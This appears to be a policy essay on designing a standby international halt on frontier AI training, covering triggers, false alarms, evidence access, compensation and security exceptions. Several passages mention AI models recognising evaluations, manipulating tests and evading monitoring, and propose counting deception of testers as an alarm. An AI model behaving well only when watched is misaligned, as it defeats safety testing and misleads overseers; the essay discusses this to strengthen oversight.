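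An official can also act when a council that needed consensus would be deadlocked. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency even though nine members of the committee were against a declaration and six were in favour.

WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared Covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, when fewer than 100 people outside China were known to have it. Detection, finding and decision had all worked reasonably well by then. But a declaration only lets the Director-General make recommendations, and many governments waited to see what happened instead of acting. The independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. An AI halt would therefore need national laws, passed during the standby period, that oblige companies to stop once the named body has decided.

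The swine flu pandemic of 2009 illustrates the opposite risk. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The disease was milder than many had feared, and critics pointed out that some WHO advisers had received money from drug companies. An official review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but the accusations still did harm. Many of the people who understand frontier AI work for AI companies, own shares in them or have publicly campaigned to stop them, so the members of a body that could activate a halt should publish their interests before the first alarm.

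### Letting one government start it

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions but included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. Any participating government could complain to the Security Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions off, or they returned. Russia and China can usually veto sanctions, but here a veto could only block the resolution keeping them off. Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions even if most of the Council objected.

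The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. It argued that the Council's resolution still listed it as a participant, but the text had not settled whether a country that had left still counted as one. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected or declined to support it, and the attempt had almost no effect.

Britain, France and Germany used snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions off received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid, arguing that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and failed to keep their own promises. Russia and China also opposed reviving the UN bodies that would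 monitor the sanctions.

The snapback voting rule worked as its drafters intended, because no ally of Iran could block the return of UN sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China accept the result. That kind of refusal would matter more for a halt than it does for sanctions. Western countries could restrict their own trade with Iran without Russia's agreement, but if the United States activated a halt and China called the activation invalid, Chinese AI training would continue.

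A one-party trigger would need two protections that the Iran resolution lacked. The text should specify who may use the trigger, including whether a party loses that right by suspending its own duties, and a challenge to the procedure should not delay the pause. The party that activates the halt should also have to stop its own training first. That would discourage frivolous use by the leading country, but it would do much less to discourage a country that was behind.

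### What the trigger could measure

In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues want the safety institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises if the institutes determine that it does. A model they are unsure about would fail the first standard without triggering a pause. Given the state of testing, that could be true of most new models.

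Proposals differ on who has to prove what. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do, although they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and suggests first deciding what result would convince them, then designing tests that could produce it. One example is a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A positive result would be hard to dismiss, but the trial would take time, and models might improve considerably before it finished.

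The treaty's designers have also suggested letting developers continue if they show that the risk of losing control of a model is below 0.002 per cent a year, or one in 50,000. The designers compare this limit to the standard for nuclear reactors. The American nuclear regulator's goal for damage to a reactor's core is less than one in 10,000 a year, so the AI limit would be five times stricter.

Nobody can measure an AI risk that small. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk is below 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 accident-free years of operation. Reactor engineers do not have that much operating experience either, so they estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails and calculate which combinations of failures would lead to an accident. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and it may behave differently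 when it detects that it is being tested.

The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The treaty would stop every frontier model at once if developers had to show that the risk was below the limit, but would probably never stop one if institutes had to show that it was above. The limit could still serve as a statement of how safe AI ought to be, but the trigger has to depend on something people can observe.

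Wagman proposes agreeing on early warning signs. These include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computation, and practices that make AI systems harder for people to follow. Certain kinds of development would slow or pause when the signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards. This answers the objection that developers can race right up to red lines. But "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" do not yet have numerical definitions, and comparing the danger with the safeguards takes judgment.

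Companies have begun to produce some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. Governments would still have to agree on which values count as an alarm and how to compare companies.

Pretraining loss, which Pachocki wants to use for common limits, is also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Each fragment is then easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would seem closer to the limit than an equally good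 OpenAI model. Measuring loss per common unit of text would help.

A limit on loss might also stop the wrong model. It would have caught OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan gives this example, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Besides loss, he would track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

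An indicator can also change so quickly that the people watching it have little time to respond. At the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2022 to early 2026, crossing Pachocki's range from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about eleven months. At the pace since then, it would take less than seven weeks. The oil agreement's 23-day procedure would take up about half of that time.

### Who gets to see the evidence

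A finding has to persuade the government that would rather continue. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, mainly to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

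If an American institute reached a finding like this, Beijing would receive the conclusion without the evidence and would wonder what was being withheld. Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese finding. The agreement could instead name a small joint panel, vetted in advance, whose members would examine the evidence on the company's premises and remove nothing.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls simply stopping "red-lighting" and approving further progress "green-lighting". He argues for building the ability to stop before there is enough evidence to require stopping. He expects approval to be harder to organise internationally because the approving body may need to see algorithms and other secrets. A panel that triggers a halt needs to see less because it has to judge only whether there is enough danger to stop, so it can begin work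 before the governments have agreed on how to approve new models.

Companies avoid the problem of sharing evidence by judging their own models. Several have published capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that require stricter safeguards once a model has them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons. This was a sensible way to handle doubt, but Anthropic gave up fairly little by doing it, since it could still sell the model. A month earlier OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

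Under these policies, the same company detects the danger, makes the finding, decides what to do and does it. This is quick, but it depends entirely on the company's willingness to act against its own interests. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Governments could use the thresholds as a first draft of what to test for, but they would have to make someone other than the company responsible for the finding.

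### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of the models that institutes examine are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. So 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 per cent, are real.

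The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on which models the institutes test. If 1 per cent of the tested models were dangerous, about 7 per cent of alarms would be real, and if 20 per cent were dangerous, about two thirds of alarms would be real. Testing only the largest or most capable models therefore makes each alarm more believable. A compute threshold can help to select these models, even though it would be a poor trigger for the halt.

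A model that passed the test could still be dangerous. Of the 865 models that set off no alarm, 10, or about 1.2 per cent, would be dangerous. Even if only one dangerous model in a hundred escaped control in a given year, a model that had passed would have about a 0.012 per cent risk of doing so, roughly six times the treaty designers' limit.

When an alarm is more likely false than true, the parties could start a long halt at once, continue training while they investigate and vote, or pause briefly and then vote. Suppose the investigation takes 30 days, confirms 90 per cent of the real dangers and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false alarms, and the governments follow its conclusion. Suppose also that a quarter of the real dangers it confirms would cause irreversible harm before the vote if training continued.

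| Response to each alarm | Short pauses | Mistaken long halts | Dangers not stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a long halt at once | 0 | 95 | 10 |
| Keep training, then vote | 0 | About 10 | 23 |
| Pause for 30 days, then vote | 135 | About 10 | 14 |

Compared with training through the investigation, pausing stops nine more dangers, with 15 short pauses for each. This seems worthwhile if the harm could be catastrophic. Compared with starting a long halt at once, pausing avoids about 85 mistaken halts but lets through four more dangers. Someone who thought any one of those four could end civilisation would prefer the long halts, and nobody could prove them wrong from these figures. But after dozens of mistaken halts, governments would probably have left the agreement long before the next real danger. Carlsmith also worries that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without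 making anyone safer.

If institutes examined 50 models a year, they would raise nearly seven alarms. Seven separate 30-day pauses of the whole industry would take up more than half the year, and no government would accept that. An alarm should therefore stop only the flagged run at first. The industry-wide pause would begin if a second team, using its own test, also found danger.

If the second test were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 42 models in 1,000 would set off both, and 77 per cent of those models would be dangerous. This would cause about two wider pauses a year. But both tests would catch only 32 of the 50 dangerous models, so a run flagged by only one test should stay stopped until investigators have explained why the results differed. In practice the errors would often coincide, because both teams would use similar methods and could overlook the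 same ability.

### Parties that want an alarm, or fear one

These figures assume honest testing, but a halt would help some parties and hurt others. A country that is behind could exaggerate an accident at its rival's laboratory, or report an alarming result from one of its own laboratories that had little to lose. It might time the report to interrupt a rival's most important training run. The leading country could instead test gently, since testers who do not try hard to bring out a dangerous ability will often fail to find it. It could also delay a scheduled test until training was complete.

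Models may also distort the results. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects more capable models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated. If a model behaved well only when observed, the test's detection rate would fall below 80 per cent without anyone noticing. An attempt by a model to deceive its testers should therefore count as an alarm in itself, as Wagman's list implies.

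If reporting an accident stops only the company that reports it, every company has a reason to hide accidents. If a report stops everyone, the reporting company loses less ground, but a struggling company may welcome the chance to stop its rivals. As a compromise, the agreement could stop the flagged run first and everyone else only after a second test. It could also reserve its heaviest penalty for hiding an accident.

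A fixed calendar of tests would make it harder for developers to put them off. If a developer missed a test date, its run would stop until the test took place, so a missing result could not count as a pass. To discourage exaggeration, the other country's testers should be able to repeat any result that a government uses to ask for a wider pause. A government whose claims repeatedly failed this check could lose for a year the right to start a pause alone, but it could still report dangers to the panel.

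### A pause that leads to a vote

A standby agreement could combine the designs, with an automatic pause, a delegated finding and a vote by governments. The periods below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | If somebody fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | The flagged run stops within a day, and nobody starts or enlarges a covered run | Inspectors disconnect the chips |
| Within 3 days | A second team tests the model | If the developer refuses access, the result counts as an alarm |
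| Day 4, if the second test confirms the danger | All covered training pauses for 30 days | National law already requires companies to stop |
| By day 30 | The joint panel reports whether it finds a serious danger | The panel counts as not having found one |
| By day 34 | The United States and China vote | The panel's finding determines the default |

Under the last line, which matters most, the halt continues if the panel finds a serious danger, and training resumes if it does not. Either outcome can be overridden only if both countries vote to do so. The conditions for ending a longer halt are a separate matter.

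Suppose the panel is right 90 per cent of the time and the governments vote with the same probabilities as before, regardless of what it finds. The halt then continues in 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 36, or about 79 per cent, of real emergencies. After a false alarm, it continues in 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 4, or about 7 per cent of cases. By comparison, requiring both votes to start a halt would have produced one in only 36 per cent of real emergencies, while requiring both votes to stop it would have continued 36 per cent of mistaken halts.

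The automatic pause also lets governments act at once, when they are least likely to agree on anything larger. It is short enough for a company to keep its staff and saved models and resume the run afterwards. It might be too short if the panel needed months to understand what had happened, so the agreement could let either country extend the pause once by 30 days.

American officials might refuse any rule under which Beijing and an expert panel could together keep American companies idle, and Chinese officials might object to the reverse. The parties could require at least one expert nominated by each country to support every finding of danger. That would make a politically motivated finding less likely, but it would let either country's experts block a genuine one. Training would then resume unless both governments voted to continue the halt.

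## Settling compensation in advance

A halt would impose losses, and whoever expects to bear them will press governments to vote against it. Compensation, in money or in kind, could weaken that pressure. Three groups might ask for it, and each would measure its loss against a different baseline, meaning the situation it says it would have been in without the halt.

| Claimant | Loss | Who could pay | Baseline |
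|---|---|---|---|
| States that give up a lead | Military and economic advantage | Rivals, through concessions on other subjects | The lead they would have kept in a continuing race |
| States that never had a lead | Better and cheaper AI than they have now | Leading states and their companies | The AI they could have bought or copied |
| Developers and investors | Spending on chips, sites and staff that no longer earns a return | Their own government, a levy on the industry, or nobody | Either the money spent or the profits expected |

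The United States would probably overstate the value of its lead, because the obvious baseline is a race that ends well. Suppose the lead is worth 100 if the next models are safe, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45, and above about 9 per cent the expected value is negative. China could also claim to be the loser, since American companies would keep the better models in service throughout the halt. No formula is likely to settle that argument, so the two governments would do better to negotiate over the lead as part of the general bargain, alongside tariffs and chip exports, than through any claims procedure.

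### What developers would lose

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the sums involved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

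A halt would cost the company far less than that. Only $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about half comes after 2030. Some of it may never fall due, because it depends on conditions, such as the supplier managing to finance and build the data centre, or because a party could terminate it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts this part at $213.8 billion.

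The chips would also remain useful. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models. A halt would therefore affect the larger of these two uses, but the company could use some of the idle chips to serve customers or rent them out.

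Suppose, using invented percentages, that a halt stops a developer from using 60% of the capacity it owes payment for that year. If it rents out half of the idle capacity at half price, it recovers 15% of its bill. It also saves 5% on electricity, so it loses 40%. The same share of Anthropic's $70.7 billion would be about $28 billion for one year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could probably survive such a year without aid.

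Some of the remaining loss would only move from one company to another. If Anthropic were released from a contract with Google, Google would have the empty building instead, and a claims body that paid both would pay twice for the same loss. Developers would also gain from a halt on everyone's training, because today's best models would stay at the frontier for longer. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and a company facing no new rivals would have less need to cut prices.

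Shareholders would want a more generous baseline, because they bought their shares expecting profits from models that do not exist yet. But nobody can check what an untrained model would have earned, particularly if governments stopped it because it might have been dangerous. A formula based on unrecoverable costs is much easier to defend, because accountants can check what a company has spent.

### Why promise anything early

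Developers can delay a halt even if they have no vote on it. They can ask a court to suspend the order, lobby the legislature, or be slow to give inspectors the records they need. A company that knows it will recover part of its costs has less reason to do any of this. Governments are also more likely to agree on a compensation formula before they know whose companies will need it most.

Unsettled claims can also make a government hesitate, and a delay of years would defeat the purpose of a halt. New Zealand planned to require plain packaging for cigarettes, but from 2013 it held back the law while the tobacco company Philip Morris pursued a claim against Australia under an investment treaty for doing the same. New Zealand passed the law in 2016, after the company had lost.

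A promise to compensate companies moves some of the resistance to a halt from those companies to finance ministries. If activating the halt would cost a government $28 billion for a single developer, its officials have a new reason to vote against activation. The promise makes activation easier only if the money is already in a fund or comes from someone other than the government that has to decide.

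Paying developers may also matter more in the United States than in China. In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and left the tutoring companies' investors to bear the loss. American companies have stronger courts and more influence over legislators. The simplest arrangement is for each government to compensate its own developers, since American taxpayers would be unlikely to agree to pay Chinese laboratories. The treaty would still need common limits on these payments, because a government could otherwise use them to build up its industry before training resumed.

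### How the promise creates the loss

In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro examined a landowner who must decide how much to build before learning whether the government will take the land. If the government promises to pay the full value of whatever is built, the owner ignores the chance that the building will be wasted and builds too much. Louis Kaplow extended the argument in 1986 to changes in the law generally. He compared such changes with other risks, which investors can spread across many holdings or insure against, and argued that government relief weakens their incentive to do so.

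A promise of full compensation can lead a developer to invest in an AI project that is expected to lose money overall. Suppose a project gains 20 if no halt comes, which is 80 per cent likely, and loses 100 if one does. Without compensation its expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so a sensible developer would not invest. With full compensation its expected value to the developer is 16, so the developer goes ahead. Whoever pays the compensation loses 20 on average, which leaves a combined expected loss of 4.

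The distortion could be larger for AI than for land. A developer who trains larger models may bring the danger closer and so make the halt more likely, whereas a landowner who adds a storey does not make a new road more likely. Large claims may also protect the developer from a halt, if the government hesitates to activate one it would have to pay for.

Anthropic pays significantly more for computing capacity under short-term contracts than under its multi-year deals, Nolan reports. It bought the short-term capacity to meet demand, but short contracts would also limit its losses in a halt, so the extra price works partly like an insurance premium. If a government promised to cover long contracts in a halt, developers would have less reason to pay that premium.

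Refusing all compensation also creates bad incentives. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that forest owners in North Carolina cut their trees earlier if the protected red-cockaded woodpecker lived nearby, because its arrival on their land would have restricted logging without compensation. A developer that expects to lose everything in a halt has a similar reason to finish its training run before anyone can stop it. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro also noted that a government that considers only its own budget may take too much property if it doesn't have to pay for it. That concern applies most to a country that could use a halt to stop its rival's companies with little loss to its own.

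### Four ways to limit the damage

Governments can keep some of the benefits of promising compensation while removing most of the incentive to overinvest. The main options give these results for the same project.

| Rule | Expected value to the developer | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 16 − 20 = −4 | No |
| Full compensation | 16 − 0 = 16 | Yes |
| Half the loss | 16 − 10 = 6 | Yes |
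| A tenth of the loss | 16 − 18 = −2 | No |
| Full cover, for a premium of 20 | 16 − 20 = −4 | No |
| Cover only for projects begun before an earlier date | 16 − 20 = −4 | No |

A cut-off date is the most effective of these. Paying for a data centre that already exists cannot cause anyone to build it, unless they built it in the hope of being paid. The date therefore has to be in the past when governments announce it. If they announced in March that they would cover everything begun by September, developers would have six months to sign contracts.

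The drawback is that the compensation would cover less over time. Advanced chips lose most of their value within a few years, so a cut-off at the start of 2027 would protect little by 2032 apart from buildings and long leases. Companies that invested later would have known the risk, so it is fair to leave them uncovered, but they would also have more reason to resist activation. Governments could add a partial payment for newer projects, but it would have to be small, because any share above 20 per cent is enough to make the project in the example go ahead.

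Insurance does not distort developers' decisions if they pay the full premium, here 20 per cent of 100. Private insurers would struggle to offer it, because a halt would bring claims from every customer at once. Governments could instead charge developers a levy on large computing sites and pay claims from that fund, so finance ministries would not have to cover them. The weakness is that officials might set the levy too low. If they thought a halt was only 10 per cent likely, they would charge 10, and the project would again be worth plus 6 to its developer. They could raise the levy as warning signs accumulated, which would itself slow investment.

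AI developers' main asset, their chips, would stay usable during a halt, so governments could compensate them by promising to rent idle chips for medical research, for running existing models in public services, or for studying how to make AI safe. Governments would get computing power for their money, and developers would still bear the losses from their own bad investments.

### What governments have paid before

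The Montreal Protocol is the best model for paying states. In 1990 its members created a fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of doing without ozone-destroying chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. They started with $160 million for three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined, as both soon did. Industrialised countries contribute according to the United Nations' budget scale. The members settled which kinds of cost the fund covers, who pays and which committee approves projects, and they renegotiate the sum every three years. They agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026.

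The fund also uses cut-off dates. It does not pay to convert factories that used the original chemicals if their owners installed the capacity after 25 July 1995, and it has set later dates for newer groups of chemicals. This is good evidence that governments can agree on such a rule and apply it for decades. The amounts the fund pays are a poor guide to compensation for an AI halt, though, because AI developers have no substitute to switch to.

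A badly designed payment can encourage companies to produce more of what they are paid to destroy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. In 2007 the researcher Michael Wara calculated that they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. To discourage companies from building new plants for the credits, the scheme admitted only plants with several years of earlier production, but some existing plants still produced more of the waste gas while they could earn credits for destroying it.

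Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how long companies may wait for compensation if the law has no formula for it. In 2010 the government extended the lives of its reactors by an average of twelve years. It reversed the decision in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, without providing compensation. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the companies could claim compensation for generating rights they had received under an earlier agreement and could no longer use, and for money they had invested in the few months when they could rely on the extension. They could not claim for the extra years themselves. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which the Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.425 billion. The court in effect chose the baseline and cut-off dates that legislators could have written into the law in 2011.

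Vattenfall had also brought a claim under an investment treaty, which lets foreign investors take a government to arbitration. It asked for about €4.7 billion in 2012 and dropped the case as part of the settlement. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other, but investors from other countries could bring claims against either of them or other members of the halt. Governments can limit such claims in advance. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, let members block them over tobacco controls, and states joining a halt could do the same for measures to carry it out.

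American companies might not win any compensation for a halt in US courts. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges have to weigh the economic effect, the owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that bans of more than a year may deserve special scepticism. An older case, closer to a halt, concerned the government's 1942 order closing most gold mines so that their miners and equipment could be used for war work. In 1958 the Court ruled that the government owed the mine owners nothing.

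Under these rulings, the United States would owe companies fairly little for a short halt, since they would keep their chips and could use them for other work. What it would owe for a halt of many years is less certain. Either way, the cases took so long that a company could not know during a crisis what it would receive. Agreeing on terms in advance would remove that doubt.

### Sharing AI with states that have none to give up

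States without leading AI developers have little to stop, but a halt needs their participation because banned training could move to their territory. Scher and colleagues expect most of these states to join once the United States and China do, and suggest encouraging them with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Access to existing models is relatively cheap to provide, because a halt would leave many chips idle that could run them for other countries. The models should stay on monitored chips, with users reaching them over the internet, since a country that received the weights could copy or retrain them. Under some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, only a joint international laboratory may develop models above a certain size. Members could also share in what it produced, although the laboratory would have to stop too if the models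 themselves were the danger.

The hard question is when to fix the terms. Members of the World Health Organization left a similar question open when they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under the agreement, countries are to share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens quickly and, in return, get a share of the vaccines, medicines and tests that companies develop from them. But the members postponed the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is to set the rules for this exchange.

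According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), negotiators fixed the size of manufacturers' commitment before the last dispute of the talks, which was about transferring technology. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production to the World Health Organization and reserve up to 10 per cent more at affordable prices, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries.

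The remaining dispute was over when companies would have to commit themselves. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts when they receive the material. The Third World Network, which campaigns on their behalf, attributes the failure to finish the annex by May 2026 largely to rich countries' reluctance to accept this. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the start of the September round raised contracts. Even the meaning of "affordable" was unsettled in 2025. Indonesia's proposal defined it as the cost of production plus a margin, but left the percentage blank.

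The countries that provide pathogens face the same hold-up problem as a country that opens its data centres first, because nobody can take back a genetic sequence after sharing it. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that in November Algeria, on behalf of the African countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Under their alternative, countries or regions would always keep the materials and data. A manufacturer would get access only by accepting an access agreement with the country or region and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the World Health Organization.

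Meanwhile, no country can join the Pandemic Agreement, because it opens for signature only after the members adopt the annex, according to PAHO, the health organisation for the Americas. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The members now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027, two years after the main text, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

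Postponing the pathogen annex would be a bad model for a halt, where the most urgent duties fall on two countries. It may still have been the only way to get a text in 2025, and the delay protects poorer countries from having to share first and bargain later. In a halt, the United States and China should be able to bring the agreement into force between themselves without waiting for a worldwide deal on benefits. Each later member could sign an access contract, binding on the companies that run the models, and begin receiving the service on the day it admits inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other for long. But smaller states would lose the power to block the whole agreement, which is the strongest leverage held by the countries negotiating the pathogen annex.

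### Fixing the formula and leaving the sum

The parties can settle almost everything about compensation before activation. They can't know the total, because it depends on how many chips are idle, what they can earn elsewhere and how long the halt lasts.

| Term | Settle before entry into force | Leave until activation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible losses | Unavoidable payments for idle chips and sites, but not expected profits | Which contracts qualify |
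| Cut-off date | A date before governments announced the scheme | Nothing |
| Formula | The share covered, and deductions for reuse, resale and savings | The prices to use in it |
| Payers | A levy on developers, with each government covering any shortfall at home | Each year's levy |
| Benefits for other states | A minimum amount of computing time and who provides it | Which models and services |
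| Claims body | Its members, deadlines and power to see accounts | The awards |

In the earlier example, the developer lost 60 − 15 − 5 = 40. If the agreed share were half and all its contracts predated the cut-off, it would receive 20. If only a quarter of the loss came from contracts made before the cut-off, it would receive 5. Both the developer and its bank could do this calculation before an alarm.

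A claims body can apply such rules even if the total is unknown. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN Security Council created a commission in 1991 to pay the victims from a share of Iraq's oil income. It received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, roughly 15 per cent of the amount claimed. Iraq made the last payment in 2022. Claimants evidently ask for far more than they can prove, so a government should not treat developers' first figures as the cost of a halt.

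Thirty years would be too long a wait for a company with monthly bills, so the body could make a part payment within, say, 60 days and correct the amount later. If the fund ran short, the body could reduce all payments by the same proportion. The text should also state that a dispute over money does not suspend the duty to stop. Otherwise, a developer could keep training by contesting its award.

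## Limiting security exceptions and military exemptions

Money may persuade companies to accept a halt, but it is unlikely to persuade a defence ministry to give up a military project. Governments usually protect such work through an exemption or an exception. An exemption places the work outside the agreement from the start. If a halt agreement exempted military AI, a defence ministry could train models of any size without declaring anything, admitting inspectors or giving a reason. An exception keeps the work under the agreement but lets a state depart from a duty in a particular case, for example by keeping inspectors out of one building during a war.

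A self-judging exception lets the state that uses it decide whether the conditions are met. A few words can create one. If a clause allows "action necessary to protect security", a court can decide what was necessary. But if it allows action that the state "considers necessary", a court can ask little more than whether the state genuinely considered the action necessary, unless the clause contains other conditions.

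### Who judges an emergency in trade law

The best-known clause of this kind is Article XXI of the GATT, which dates from 1947 and still binds members of the WTO. It lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". No dispute panel ruled until 2019 on whether a member could also judge for itself that an action met one of these conditions.

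In the WTO case *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it was acting in an emergency, so the panel had no authority over the matter. The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three circumstances would limit nothing if each state decided whether they existed, so a panel could check whether there was an emergency. An emergency could be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, but an ordinary political or economic dispute was not enough.

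The panel gave states more discretion on the other questions. A member can generally define its own essential security interests, provided it does so in good faith and explains them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more detailed the explanation has to be. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was clearly an emergency and its restrictions were not implausible as a response. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory".

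The United States has never accepted this division. In 2018 it imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel found that Article XXI did not justify the duties because the United States had not imposed them in time of war or other emergency in international relations. Third World Network reported that all four panels reached this conclusion and recommended that the United States comply.

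The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the rulings the day they came out and said the duties would stay (USTR 2022). The United States appealed in January 2023. It had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, so any appeal could only go into a "legal void", as FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* had pointed out.

The American argument has some merit. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023), Ambassador María Pagán objected that governments have to anticipate threats, but the panels would let them act only once it was too late. She suggested that a country harmed by a security measure should instead seek "rebalancing", a compensating change in the terms of trade that doesn't require anyone to judge the security claim.

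In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), the Trump administration proposed an official interpretation that would leave every question to the state.

| Question | Who decides under the 2019 ruling | Who would decide under the American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency? | The panel | The state |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith and with an explanation | The state |
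| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | The panel | The state |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state | The state |

A panel would only record that the state had used the exception. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024 but stressed rebalancing as the remedy. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) points out that the new paper's section on security does not mention rebalancing, and that it is unclear whether the offer still stands. The WTO conference where ministers were to discuss reform ended in failure, according to the Centre for European Reform (2026).

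Article XXI would be a poor model for a halt even if everyone accepted the 2019 ruling. Governments would probably activate a halt when tension between the United States and China was heightened, and the panel counted heightened tension as one kind of emergency. The exception could then become available on the same day the duty to stop began.

### What good faith adds

A state that decides for itself whether a security exception applies must still act in good faith, but a court can enforce this only lightly. In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008), the International Court of Justice considered France's refusal to hand over the file on the death in Djibouti of the French judge Bernard Borrel. A 1986 convention required the two countries to help each other's criminal investigations, but a state could refuse if it considered that helping was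 likely to harm its security or other essential interests. It had to give reasons for refusing.

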